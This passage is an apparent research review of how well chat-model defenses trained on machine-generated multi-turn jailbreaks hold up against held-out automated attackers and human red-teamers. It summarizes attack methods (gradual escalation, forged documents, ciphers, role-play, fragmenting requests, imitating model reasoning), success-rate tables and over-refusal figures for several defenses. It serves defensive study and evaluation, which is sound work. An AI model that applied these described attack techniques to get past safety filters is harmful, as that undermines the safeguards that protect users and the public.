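The headline 22.6% is for X-Teaming, which generated XGuard-Train, so the model had already trained on that attacker's output. The 18.9% for ActorAttack is the result for an attacker left out of training. Each dataset protected best against the attacker that generated it. Measured in percentage points, XGuard-Train gave about 70% as much protection against ActorAttack as SafeMTData did, and SafeMTData gave a little over half as much protection against X-Teaming as XGuard-Train did.

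The same two datasets generalized reasonably well on another model, but on Qwen 2.5 7B little of their protection carried over to attacks left out of training. SafeMTData reduced X-Teaming's success rate only from 79.2% to 77.4%, while XGuard-Train reduced it to 40.9%. XGuard-Train reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 21.4% to 18.2%, while SafeMTData reduced it to 8.8%.

X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of requests against one SafeMTData model and 49.1% against another because the tests had different setups. The first model was Llama 3 8B, and the second was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also trained on ordinary data from Tulu-Mix. The size of the attack matters too. The main text of the X-Teaming paper gives success rates of 49.1% for SafeMTData and 22.6% for XGuard-Train, but its results table gives 93.7% and 52.2% for a larger attack with 50 plans, ten turns and up to five rewrites per message.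 XGuard-Train still did much better than SafeMTData against the larger attack. Rahman and colleagues don't report how a model with only ordinary training did against it, so it is unclear how much of the original protection remained.

### Training on five attackers at once

Miah and colleagues ran the broadest held-out test of these datasets while evaluating TRACE, their own defense. (He and colleagues also call their method TRACE, but it is unrelated.) TRACE's assessment of the conversation, which the user doesn't see, has four parts:

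1. The model lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types that include gradual escalation, claims of authority and using earlier refusals as leverage.
2. It makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is hostile, and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses an action from the risk score: answer fully at 1 or 2, answer cautiously at 3, and decline at 4 or 5.

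In the conversation about the detective novel, a question about the country house would get a 1. The question about which alibi is flawed could come from a curious fan, but the preceding questions make a hostile reading more plausible, so the model should decline.

The 4,000 hostile training conversations came from five attacks: Crescendo, ActorAttack, X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks and ICON. Chain-of-Attacks searches through sequences of innocent-looking questions and backtracks when one fails. ICON places the harmful request inside a forged document, such as a script or a report. Miah and colleagues added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments for the model to imitate.

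After supervised fine-tuning came reinforcement learning. For each conversation, the model wrote eight outputs, and each output got three rewards: one for the risk score, one for the signs of manipulation, and one for whether the reply suited the situation. Output *i* became more or less likely according to

*A_i* = Σ_*k* *w_k* (*R_{k,i}* − mean of *R_k* over the eight outputs).

*R_{k,i}* is the output's reward of type *k*. The weights *w_k* are 0.3 for the risk score, 0.2 for the signs and 0.5 for the reply. A correct risk score earns 1, a score one point too high earns −0.2, one point too low earns −0.4, and anything further off earns −1. Suppose the correct score is 4, and half of the outputs give 4 while the other half give 3. Their average reward for the risk score is 0.3. With the weight of 0.3, the correct outputs therefore gain 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21 from this part, and the others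 lose 0.21. A score one point too lenient is penalized more than a score one point too strict, but the reward for the reply also penalizes refusing a harmless request.

For the final test, Miah and colleagues set aside 120 harmful requests and two attacks. FITD, short for "foot in the door", asks for slightly more at each turn. AMA builds an analogy over several turns, then switches to the harmful subject. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B and versions of it with different defenses. X-Guard is the version trained on XGuard-Train. STAIR also reasons before answering but was not trained on multi-turn attacks. The last row shows the average share of harmless but sensitive prompts that each model fully answered.

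| Attack | No defense | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| FITD (held out from TRACE) | 80.8% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
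| AMA (held out from TRACE) | 48.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Average of the seven | 74.9% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 93.0% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 53.1% | 93.3% |

TRACE has the best average by a wide margin and answers as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. Most of its lead comes from the five attacks it trained on, where it averages 12.5% against STAIR's 35.2%. On the two held-out attacks, TRACE averages 19.6% and STAIR 22.1%, and on one of them, AMA, the two defenses differ by a single request. Training on five kinds of multi-turn attack gave TRACE hardly any more protection against new attacks than STAIR got from single messages. But STAIR refuses almost half of the harmless prompts, so TRACE's main advantage on unfamiliar attacks is that it better distinguishes them from harmless requests.

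The training method seems to matter as much as the variety of attacks. When TRACE was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, FITD succeeded against it on 35.0% of requests and AMA on 29.2%. X-Guard, whose hostile training conversations came from one attack, did about as well against FITD (37.5%) and better against AMA (23.3%). TRACE did better than X-Guard against both attacks only after reinforcement learning.

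X-Teaming was the only attack in the table that X-Guard had been trained on. The other six succeeded on 42% of requests on average, down from 72% without a defense. The proportional reduction was no larger for X-Teaming itself, which still succeeded 58.3% of the time with only three plans, although Rahman and colleagues had reported 22.6%. Miah and colleagues ran X-Teaming with a newer attacker model, Qwen3 32B, and a newer judge. A model can evidently learn to resist one version of an attack and still be vulnerable when a different language model writes the messages.

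Red-Queen-Guard's training data used a single kind of deception and included none of the seven attacks. It still halved the attacks' average success rate. The one large exception was ICON, whose success rate fell only from 86.7% to 80.0%. Red-Queen-Guard also resisted X-Teaming better than X-Guard did, so varied training data doesn't guarantee better protection. The comparison doesn't show that narrow data is better, because Red-Queen-Guard also refused more harmless prompts and was trained with direct preference optimization instead of supervised fine-tuning.

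Miah and colleagues also tested Llama without extra training, instead giving it written instructions to consider the whole conversation and watch for escalation. The attacks succeeded on 44.0% of requests on average, almost the same rate as against X-Guard. But the instructed model fully answered only 61.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 87.5% for X-Guard. XGuard-Train's main benefit over the instructions was therefore fewer unnecessary refusals.

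Two further tests of TRACE also used unfamiliar attacks. Training Qwen3 8B the same way reduced FITD's success rate from 89.9% to 15.0%, but AMA's only from 31.7% to 19.2%. On Llama, TRACE reduced the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that develops its own single-message strategies, from 67.5% to 11.7% within three attempts per request and from 90.8% to 38.3% within ten. Allowing ten attempts instead of three therefore offset a good part of the reduction.

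Miah and colleagues also estimated how much work each successful attack took. They divided the average effort per request by the success rate, then compared the result with the same figure for the undefended model:

(*b*_defended / *s*_defended) / (*b*_undefended / *s*_undefended).

Here *b* is the average effort, counted in turns, attempts or rounds of revision depending on the attack, and *s* is the success rate. With TRACE, a successful ICON attack took 122 times as much effort. Among the held-out attacks, a success took 6.5 times as much effort with FITD and 3.1 times as much with AMA. An attacker who can make three times as many attempts could offset most of the protection against AMA.

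### What changes inside the model

Studies of models' internal activity suggest why a defense trained on one kind of attack can fail against another. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a model defended with representation rerouting (RR), which was trained on single-turn attacks, and compared its activity on the same harmful reply after a direct request and after a full Crescendo conversation. After the direct request, the activity resembled that on the harmful examples from RR's training, but after the Crescendo conversation it mostly resembled that on harmless examples.

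RR has nothing to disrupt if a conversation keeps the model's internal activity away from that of the harmful examples. Adding a single earlier turn usually shifted this activity sharply. The model's own earlier answers sometimes contributed to the shift. When the researchers hid those answers from the model, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations. In others it made little difference, which suggests that the user's messages caused most of the shift in those cases.

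The protection was also uneven across subjects. RR reduced automated Crescendo's success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on a request about an incendiary weapon, but barely changed it on one about an illegal drug (23.5% to 23.1%). Each request had only about 20 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance, but the drop for the weapon request is too large to dismiss.

Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifiers may detect some other difference between single messages and conversations instead of harmfulness. They studied only Crescendo attacks, on a model with no multi-turn training. Their explanation could plausibly apply to a model trained on ActorAttack and then attacked with X-Teaming, but nobody has shown that the same thing happens inside such a model.

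Lu and colleagues examined models' internal activations after training on SafeMTData. With several training methods, the activations for harmful answers still overlapped with those for harmless answers on similar subjects. They attribute over-refusal to this overlap, because a model without a clear boundary has to treat some harmless questions as attacks in order to stop the real ones. X-Boundary pushes the two groups apart, which is how it kept most of the protection with fewer refusals.

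NBF-LLM, the filter that tracks whether a conversation leaves a region learned as safe, was trained on data that included ActorAttack and Crescendo but not ICON or X-Teaming. In Miah and colleagues' tests of the filter, ActorAttack succeeded on 7.5% of requests and Crescendo on 60.0%. ICON also succeeded on 7.5%, and X-Teaming on 85.8%. How well the filter worked depended on where an attack's conversations fell relative to the region's boundary, which was hard to predict from whether the attack was in the training data.

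### How well a machine stands in for a person

A defense can perform very differently against different held-out attackers, so no single one can stand in for human attackers. Red-Queen-Guard reduced ActorAttack's success rate by 80%, FITD's by 41% and ICON's by 8%. A developer who tested it against only one of these attacks could judge it excellent or useless, depending on the attack. Part of the spread comes from the attacks' different budgets, since an attack that gets many attempts can keep a high success rate even if each attempt becomes much less likely to work. But human attackers also differ in how long they persist, so the difference in budgets doesn't make any single result a better guide to them.

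Held-out attacks can also be less new than they seem. In Miah and colleagues' study, Qwen3 32B wrote many of TRACE's training conversations and was also the main attacker model in the tests, so the two held-out methods, FITD and AMA, may have produced familiar wording. The researchers also drew on FITD and the psychology experiment that inspired it when they designed TRACE's list of manipulation signs. AMA is therefore the more demanding test, and TRACE reduced AMA's success rate by less than FITD's.

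Miah and colleagues scored each attack by its own rules, and FITD's are lenient. Under Zhang and colleagues' three-judge rule, FITD's success rate on ordinary Llama 3 8B fell from 93.1% to 25.2%. Some of TRACE's reduction in FITD's success rate may therefore come from replies that were never very harmful.

The automated attackers differ from a person most in how they adapt. FITD and AMA revise their messages when the target resists, but unlike Scale's red-teamers, they follow a procedure written before the defense existed. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew TRACE's 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, but neither held-out attack was designed to do so.

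A poor result against a held-out attacker is more informative about human attackers than a good one. Rahman and colleagues released X-Teaming's code, so a person with no skill at persuasion can attack a model trained on SafeMTData by running a program that succeeded on 91.8% of requests, and can change its plans if it fails. TRACE's 19.2% against AMA is weaker evidence that TRACE would hold against a person, because a person isn't limited to AMA.

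## Humans and automated attackers on the same targets

A held-out automated attacker could replace human testers if the two usually gave similar results. A few studies have compared people and machines on the same targets, and the results have changed quickly. In October 2025, a large group of competitors did better than an automated attack on the same defenses. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker that beat human-written attacks by a wide margin. Both results mainly concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about gradual escalation.

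### Twelve defenses, two kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, eight of which they tested for prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model reads messages and files and acts through software tools. More than 500 people joined the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges.

| Kind of defense | Trained on attacks? | Automated attacks | People |
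|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Only RPO, whose instructions an algorithm tuned against earlier attacks | 95–99% | 265 successes against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching |
| Extra training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Yes | 96–100% | Broke MetaSecAlign; didn't attack the others |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Yes for the first three; Model Armor is proprietary | 71–94% | Hundreds of successes |
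| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Data Sentinel only | Over 80% | 69 successes against MELON |

For defenses that could protect several models, the automated attack success rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with success rates between 47% and 81% against the same defenses.

Circuit Breakers is the method behind RR, the defense that Scale's red-teamers broke on 51.7% of requests. The automated attack reached 100% under easier conditions, so its higher score doesn't show that machines had overtaken people. The attacking program had access to the probabilities the model assigned to particular harmful words and to the methods section of the defense's own paper. It also got 32 sessions of five attempts each per request. The red-teamers had only a chat window and usually half an hour.

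MetaSecAlign is the closest of the twelve to a model hardened on synthetic conversations, because programs generated the attacks in its training data. It is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, and Nasr and colleagues also tested the original model. A standard attack template succeeded 35% of the time on the original and 5% on MetaSecAlign. Their adaptive search attack succeeded 100% of the time on the original and 96% on MetaSecAlign, though the median number of queries per success rose from 14 to 37. Testing with only the template would have led a developer to conclude that the training worked well.

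For five of the defenses that work from outside the model, the competition also compared how often people succeeded with and without the defense, which the Scale study didn't do. Participants didn't know whether a defense was present. MELON cut the share of successful attempts on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, and Spotlighting cut it on Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, people succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), and PromptGuard showed the same pattern. The defenses probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have attacked the models with and without the defense, or the same people may have reused attacks that had worked. Participants also lost points for long attacks, so some kept resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

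### One program against a crowd

Human attackers and the automated search attack were tested on the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The models included MetaSecAlign, which was trained on machine-made attacks, so people also got past that kind of training.

The comparison favors the people, because up to about 500 could try each scenario, while the program had one run of at most 800 queries. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed in about 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³), though differences in difficulty between scenarios would lower that figure. Nasr and colleagues also expect several independent runs to help a lot, since results varied widely between runs. More queries within a run might not help, because the search usually stopped improving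 after 100 to 200.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. By late 2025, an automated attacker was about as good as a committed individual at this task. Human attackers as a group still did better than the program, and a company that releases a chatbot has to defend it against many people.

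### An attacker that trains against its targets

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack included.

OpenAI has since done something similar with language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained by self-play. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and a place to insert text, such as the body of one email. It tries drafts on a defending model, sees what the defender does, revises, and submits a final attack, which earns a reward if it works. The defender gets a reward for resisting and for finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both models then update.

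In early runs with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders, it learned to probe each one's weaknesses, and attacks that broke one model often failed on others. OpenAI used about as much computing power as it did for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

A smaller experiment trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one that had only instructions, a fixed one that could also test its drafts, and one that was itself in training. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up the most resistant on tests outside the training data. The attackers behind SafeMTData and XGuard-Train were fixed. The experiment covered only direct prompt injection, OpenAI's term for a message in the conversation that tries to override the developer's instructions.

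### What the human figure measures

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal recreation of the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* GPT-Red had not trained on them.

Over three weeks, the 464 participants in that competition made about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000, an average of 585 each. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. Participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the model's response before asking for a verdict. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, so many of them were presumably not motivated mainly by money.

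The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that these people broke together. The organizers built a test set from the successful attacks, keeping at most nine per model in each scenario. Its 109 attacks on GPT-5.1 must therefore come from at least 13 scenarios, or 32% of all 41. The share would be even higher if some scenarios were never open to attacks on GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second half of the main competition.

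The 13% seems instead to be an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they removed the human-written attack from each example, had a model write a new one, and compared average success rates. If so, they compared GPT-Red's attack on each scenario, which was revised against GPT-5.1, with human attacks that may have been written for other models. The organizers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.

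Another result from the same test supports this reading. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attacks when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the human attacks therefore probably comes from revising against the right model, as the competitors could when they wrote theirs. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had that access, so its training helps too.

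GPT-Red is a strong attacker, and one of its attacks is much more likely to work than a typical human one. But the 84% and 13% figures don't show whether it would beat the human attackers as a group on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate.

### The model hardened on its attacks

OpenAI used prompt injections from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train several previous models. Attack success rates on GPT-5.6 vary greatly from test to test.

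| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios from the public competition | Below 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% (94.8% on GPT-5.1) |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole subject area kept out of training | Between 11% and just under 50% |
| Recorded human attacks from the public competition | 0% |

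The 0.05% success rate that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol is for attacks by the program that supplied the training data. The fourth row reports a harder test. For part of it, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some kinds of task out of training, including all agentic coding. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, so the true rates are probably a little lower. Even so, the success rate for attacks outside the training data was at least 200 times the 0.05% figure.

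The third row suggests that an automated attacker can discover tactics that also work for human attackers. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, and OpenAI trained its models to resist them. In the public competition, this tactic had the highest success rate per attempt of any that humans used, at 4.3%. GPT-5.6's resistance to it should therefore help against human attackers too, at least until they change tactics.

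Only the last row covers the competition's human attacks, and those were replayed. Wallace and colleagues report no test in which people attacked GPT-5.6 live. The perfect score on replayed attacks is encouraging, but a model can resist most replayed attacks and still be broken by live attackers. When the competition's organizers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, only 2.5% worked, yet live participants had broken the same model in 13 of 37 scenarios, using about 12,000 attempts.

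The replayed attacks succeeded so rarely partly because most of them had been aimed at weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target of 344 and Opus 4.5 of only 44. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Replaying attacks written for weaker models is therefore a poor test of a stronger one. GPT-5.6 also had an advantage because OpenAI tested it with a high level of reasoning, while the competition had turned reasoning off for most models. Kimi K2 was the only model the organizers tested both ways, and reasoning lowered the success rate of replayed attacks on it from 35% to 30%.

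### Attackers that hold a conversation

The closest comparison for chat jailbreaks comes from Scale AI, whose 2024 study found that people did much better than automated attacks. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) persuaded commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 to act as red-teamers and attack other chatbots over several turns. The targets were GPT-4o and the more resistant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 200 HarmBench requests for each. People also attacked the same targets, using the procedure from the 2024 study.

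The attacker plans an approach, holds a conversation, usually of three or six turns, and gets a verdict from a judge. If the attempt fails, it reviews what went wrong and tries again with access to its past failures. It gets up to ten rounds with a strategy it chooses. If those all fail, it works through eight strategies written by experienced red-teamers, with up to ten rounds for each.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, matching the expert red-teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attacking model, o3, succeeded on 60.5%, and at least one other method in the comparison did better. The automated attacker therefore matched people on the easier target, where success rates were too high to leave much room for a difference. Kritz and colleagues put little weight on the comparison with people and consider it more useful to compare the attacking models with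 one another.

Saying that the attacking models "matched" humans also slightly overstates what the models did on their own. A human red-teamer wrote the conversation that got them to cooperate, and their success rates include requests where a human strategy worked after the model's own ideas had failed. The human strategies helped more against the harder target. If an attacking model needs human ideas to get past a strong defense, training data from that model alone may lack those ideas.

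The automated attackers learned as human red-teamers do. On GPT-4o, none of them found a useful attack in the first round, before seeing how the target responded, and their success grew over later rounds. They also sometimes wrote attacks unlike anything the researchers expected from people. Two attackers can therefore have the same success rate with very different messages, and training a defense on one wouldn't necessarily protect against the other.

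### Stronger models attack better

Automated attackers succeed more often when they run on more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attackers and targets, and found that an attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro. Scores on the test's social science questions predicted success better than scores on its science and mathematics questions. This may be because persuasion matters more to these attacks than technical knowledge.

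For a given target, they describe the attack success rate with

logit(ASR) = α + βδ, where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

ASR is the attack success rate per request. The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's, and α and β are fitted to the results. Against a target that scores 85%, the strongest attacker in the study, which scored about 62%, has a gap of −1.2. A person, whom Panfilov and colleagues place at 89.8%, has a gap of +0.4. Against a target that scores 92%, the person's gap falls to −0.3. Attacking models can improve as targets do, but the person's score is fixed, which explains the study's forecast for human attackers.

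The formula leaves out differences in safety training, which can be large. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. One of them was Llama 3 8B, the model on which all four defenses in Scale's 2024 study were built. Such training can evidently protect a model against attackers more capable than itself, at least when those attackers are other language models.

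Results from live attackers give the forecast only weak support. Across the 13 models in the public competition, those with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly harder for people to break, but the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, yet 8.5% of attempts succeeded on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. A model's developer mattered more than its capability. Thirteen models are too few to rule the forecast out, and prompt injection may not follow the same curve as the jailbreaks that Panfilov and colleagues studied.

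### From prompt injection to gradual escalation

A model can resist prompt injection by ranking instructions by their source, but this ranking doesn't help against gradual escalation. OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or email. If a web page contains an instruction to reveal the murderer, the detective-novel chatbot can ignore it because of where it came from. But when a user asks which of the guests' alibis is flawed, the question comes from the person the chatbot is supposed to help, so the chatbot has to work out from the earlier turns where the conversation is heading.

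The attackers' task is different too. The public competition allowed the attacker one piece of text and the model one turn to act on it, and its organizers say they didn't study escalation over several turns. GPT-5.6's success there is good evidence that self-play can harden a model against a large family of attacks without making it refuse ordinary work, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist a user who builds up to an attack over an hour of friendly conversation.

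GPT-Red's training included some escalation. In some tasks, it steered an innocent conversation, such as one about fixing software, toward a request for help with malware. A scoring guide measured how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible, and attacks were rejected if they didn't read like something a real user might write. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on other tasks, and their results for GPT-5.6 cover only prompt injection. They plan to extend the training to multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

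## Deployed safeguards under long human testing and real misuse

Developers can supplement a chat model's own refusals with filters that read what users send and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. The best evidence that synthetic training can hold up against people comes from filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic trained largely on machine-written examples and then paid people to attack for two months. Nobody found a method that reliably got past them, but the filters also refused almost half of ordinary traffic.

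### What the filters learn from

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining household chemicals (permitted) and purifying restricted ones (forbidden). A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then has models translate or paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The input filter learns to judge prompts from this data. The output filter rescores the reply after each new piece of text and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

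The constitution's examples mostly show a filter what forbidden content looks like, whereas SafeMTData and XGuard-Train mostly show a model what attack conversations look like. A filter for the detective-novel chatbot could learn to recognize a passage that names the murderer and stop it whether the user had asked outright or had spent an hour on the guests' alibis. That may be why the training also works against human attackers, whose messages vary much more than the harmful answers they want.

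The filters that people attacked had also been trained on attacks from automated red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, had it write attack templates, and used further calls to the model to fill them in. The method could produce multi-turn attacks, but these don't necessarily escalate gradually. Adding the automated attacks improved the filters, but this result is for all the automated attacks combined, including single-message ones.

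### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They got ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the program, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

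A model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from an unrestricted model. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half as much detail as the unrestricted model's answers. No report contained similarly detailed answers to more than five questions, and no person's reports together contained such answers to more than six.

Attacks succeeded on individual questions even though none was a universal jailbreak. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. If success is counted per request, as in Scale's 2024 study, the red-teamers as a group succeeded on all ten. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful attackers reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out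 very long replies that happened to contain enough of the details the grader checked for.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a weapon takes many steps to make. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. Over a 50-step process, that leaves about 20 steps with only partial help, so the chance of finishing falls by a factor of

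(0.95 / 0.50)^20 ≈ 376,000.

The calculation leaves out that a real attacker could repeat a failed step or ask again. It also doesn't apply to harms that need only one good answer, such as a convincing fraudulent email.

To measure how much each part of the system contributed, the researchers tested a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts on different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against Claude with its usual safety training. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Claude's refusal training therefore stopped very few of these human attacks, and the filters stopped most of the rest. The success rate was low even without safety training because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters.

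That protection came from a system that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic's much cheaper version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the paper's only tests of it used automated attacks. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. Its training data also left out the automated red-teaming because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden content. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the first system, not on the one that raised refusals by 0.38 points.

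### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a system with filters for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method and the challenge results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours. A chart caption gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who tried but didn't pass it.

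Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the test had ended on the fifth day, it would have recorded no complete success, which shows that results against adaptive attackers can depend heavily on when testing stops.

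The most successful methods were ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection. Gradual escalation was not among them, although some of the paid red-teamers had tried it. It may work badly against a filter that reads the model's replies, or people may have found faster methods.

Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They could see from an automatic grader's results whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal could learn this only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. Normally, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filters and fix the weaknesses those users found.

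### Later versions

People kept finding ways past the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or get the model to reply in disguised terms that an output filter couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less useful. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%.

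Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To cut costs, the latest version first checks all traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system averages their two scores.

The probe's training has to deal with a problem that gradual escalation also poses. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating that shared beginning as safe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position *t* by

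*w_t* = exp(*z_t*/τ) / Σ_*s* exp(*z_s*/τ),

where *z_t* is the probe's recent average score, higher meaning more harmful, and τ is set to 1. A position that scores −4 then counts about 3,000 times less than one that scores 4. In a conversation about the novel, the probe could call the description of the country house harmless and still learn to flag the answer that gives the murderer away.

Paid red-teamers attacked four versions, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. A universal jailbreak in this test had to draw answers to all eight.

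| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | None | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

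Attackers took an average of 27 hours, by their own count, to find the universal jailbreaks in the oldest version, and 100 hours in the next. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the latest version, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. The latest version has by far the best combination of low cost and few refusals, but the evidence that it is harder to break than the oldest is weaker than the table suggests. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The absence of universal jailbreaks also depends on who was looking, since experts outside the paid program found some in the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

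Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The best probe let through harmful answers in about 1.4% of them. The exchanges came only from people whose attacks had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other people's attacks had been. Some of the later filters' resistance may therefore come from human data. The researchers also list automated red-teaming as a future way to improve the training data.

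Anthropic's results are good evidence that filters trained mostly on synthetic data can make human attackers work for days when the filters cover a narrow subject. They are weaker evidence about escalation training, because nobody has compared filters trained with and without multi-turn examples against the same attackers.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Part of the difference is that an already public attack worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most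 heavily defended subjects.

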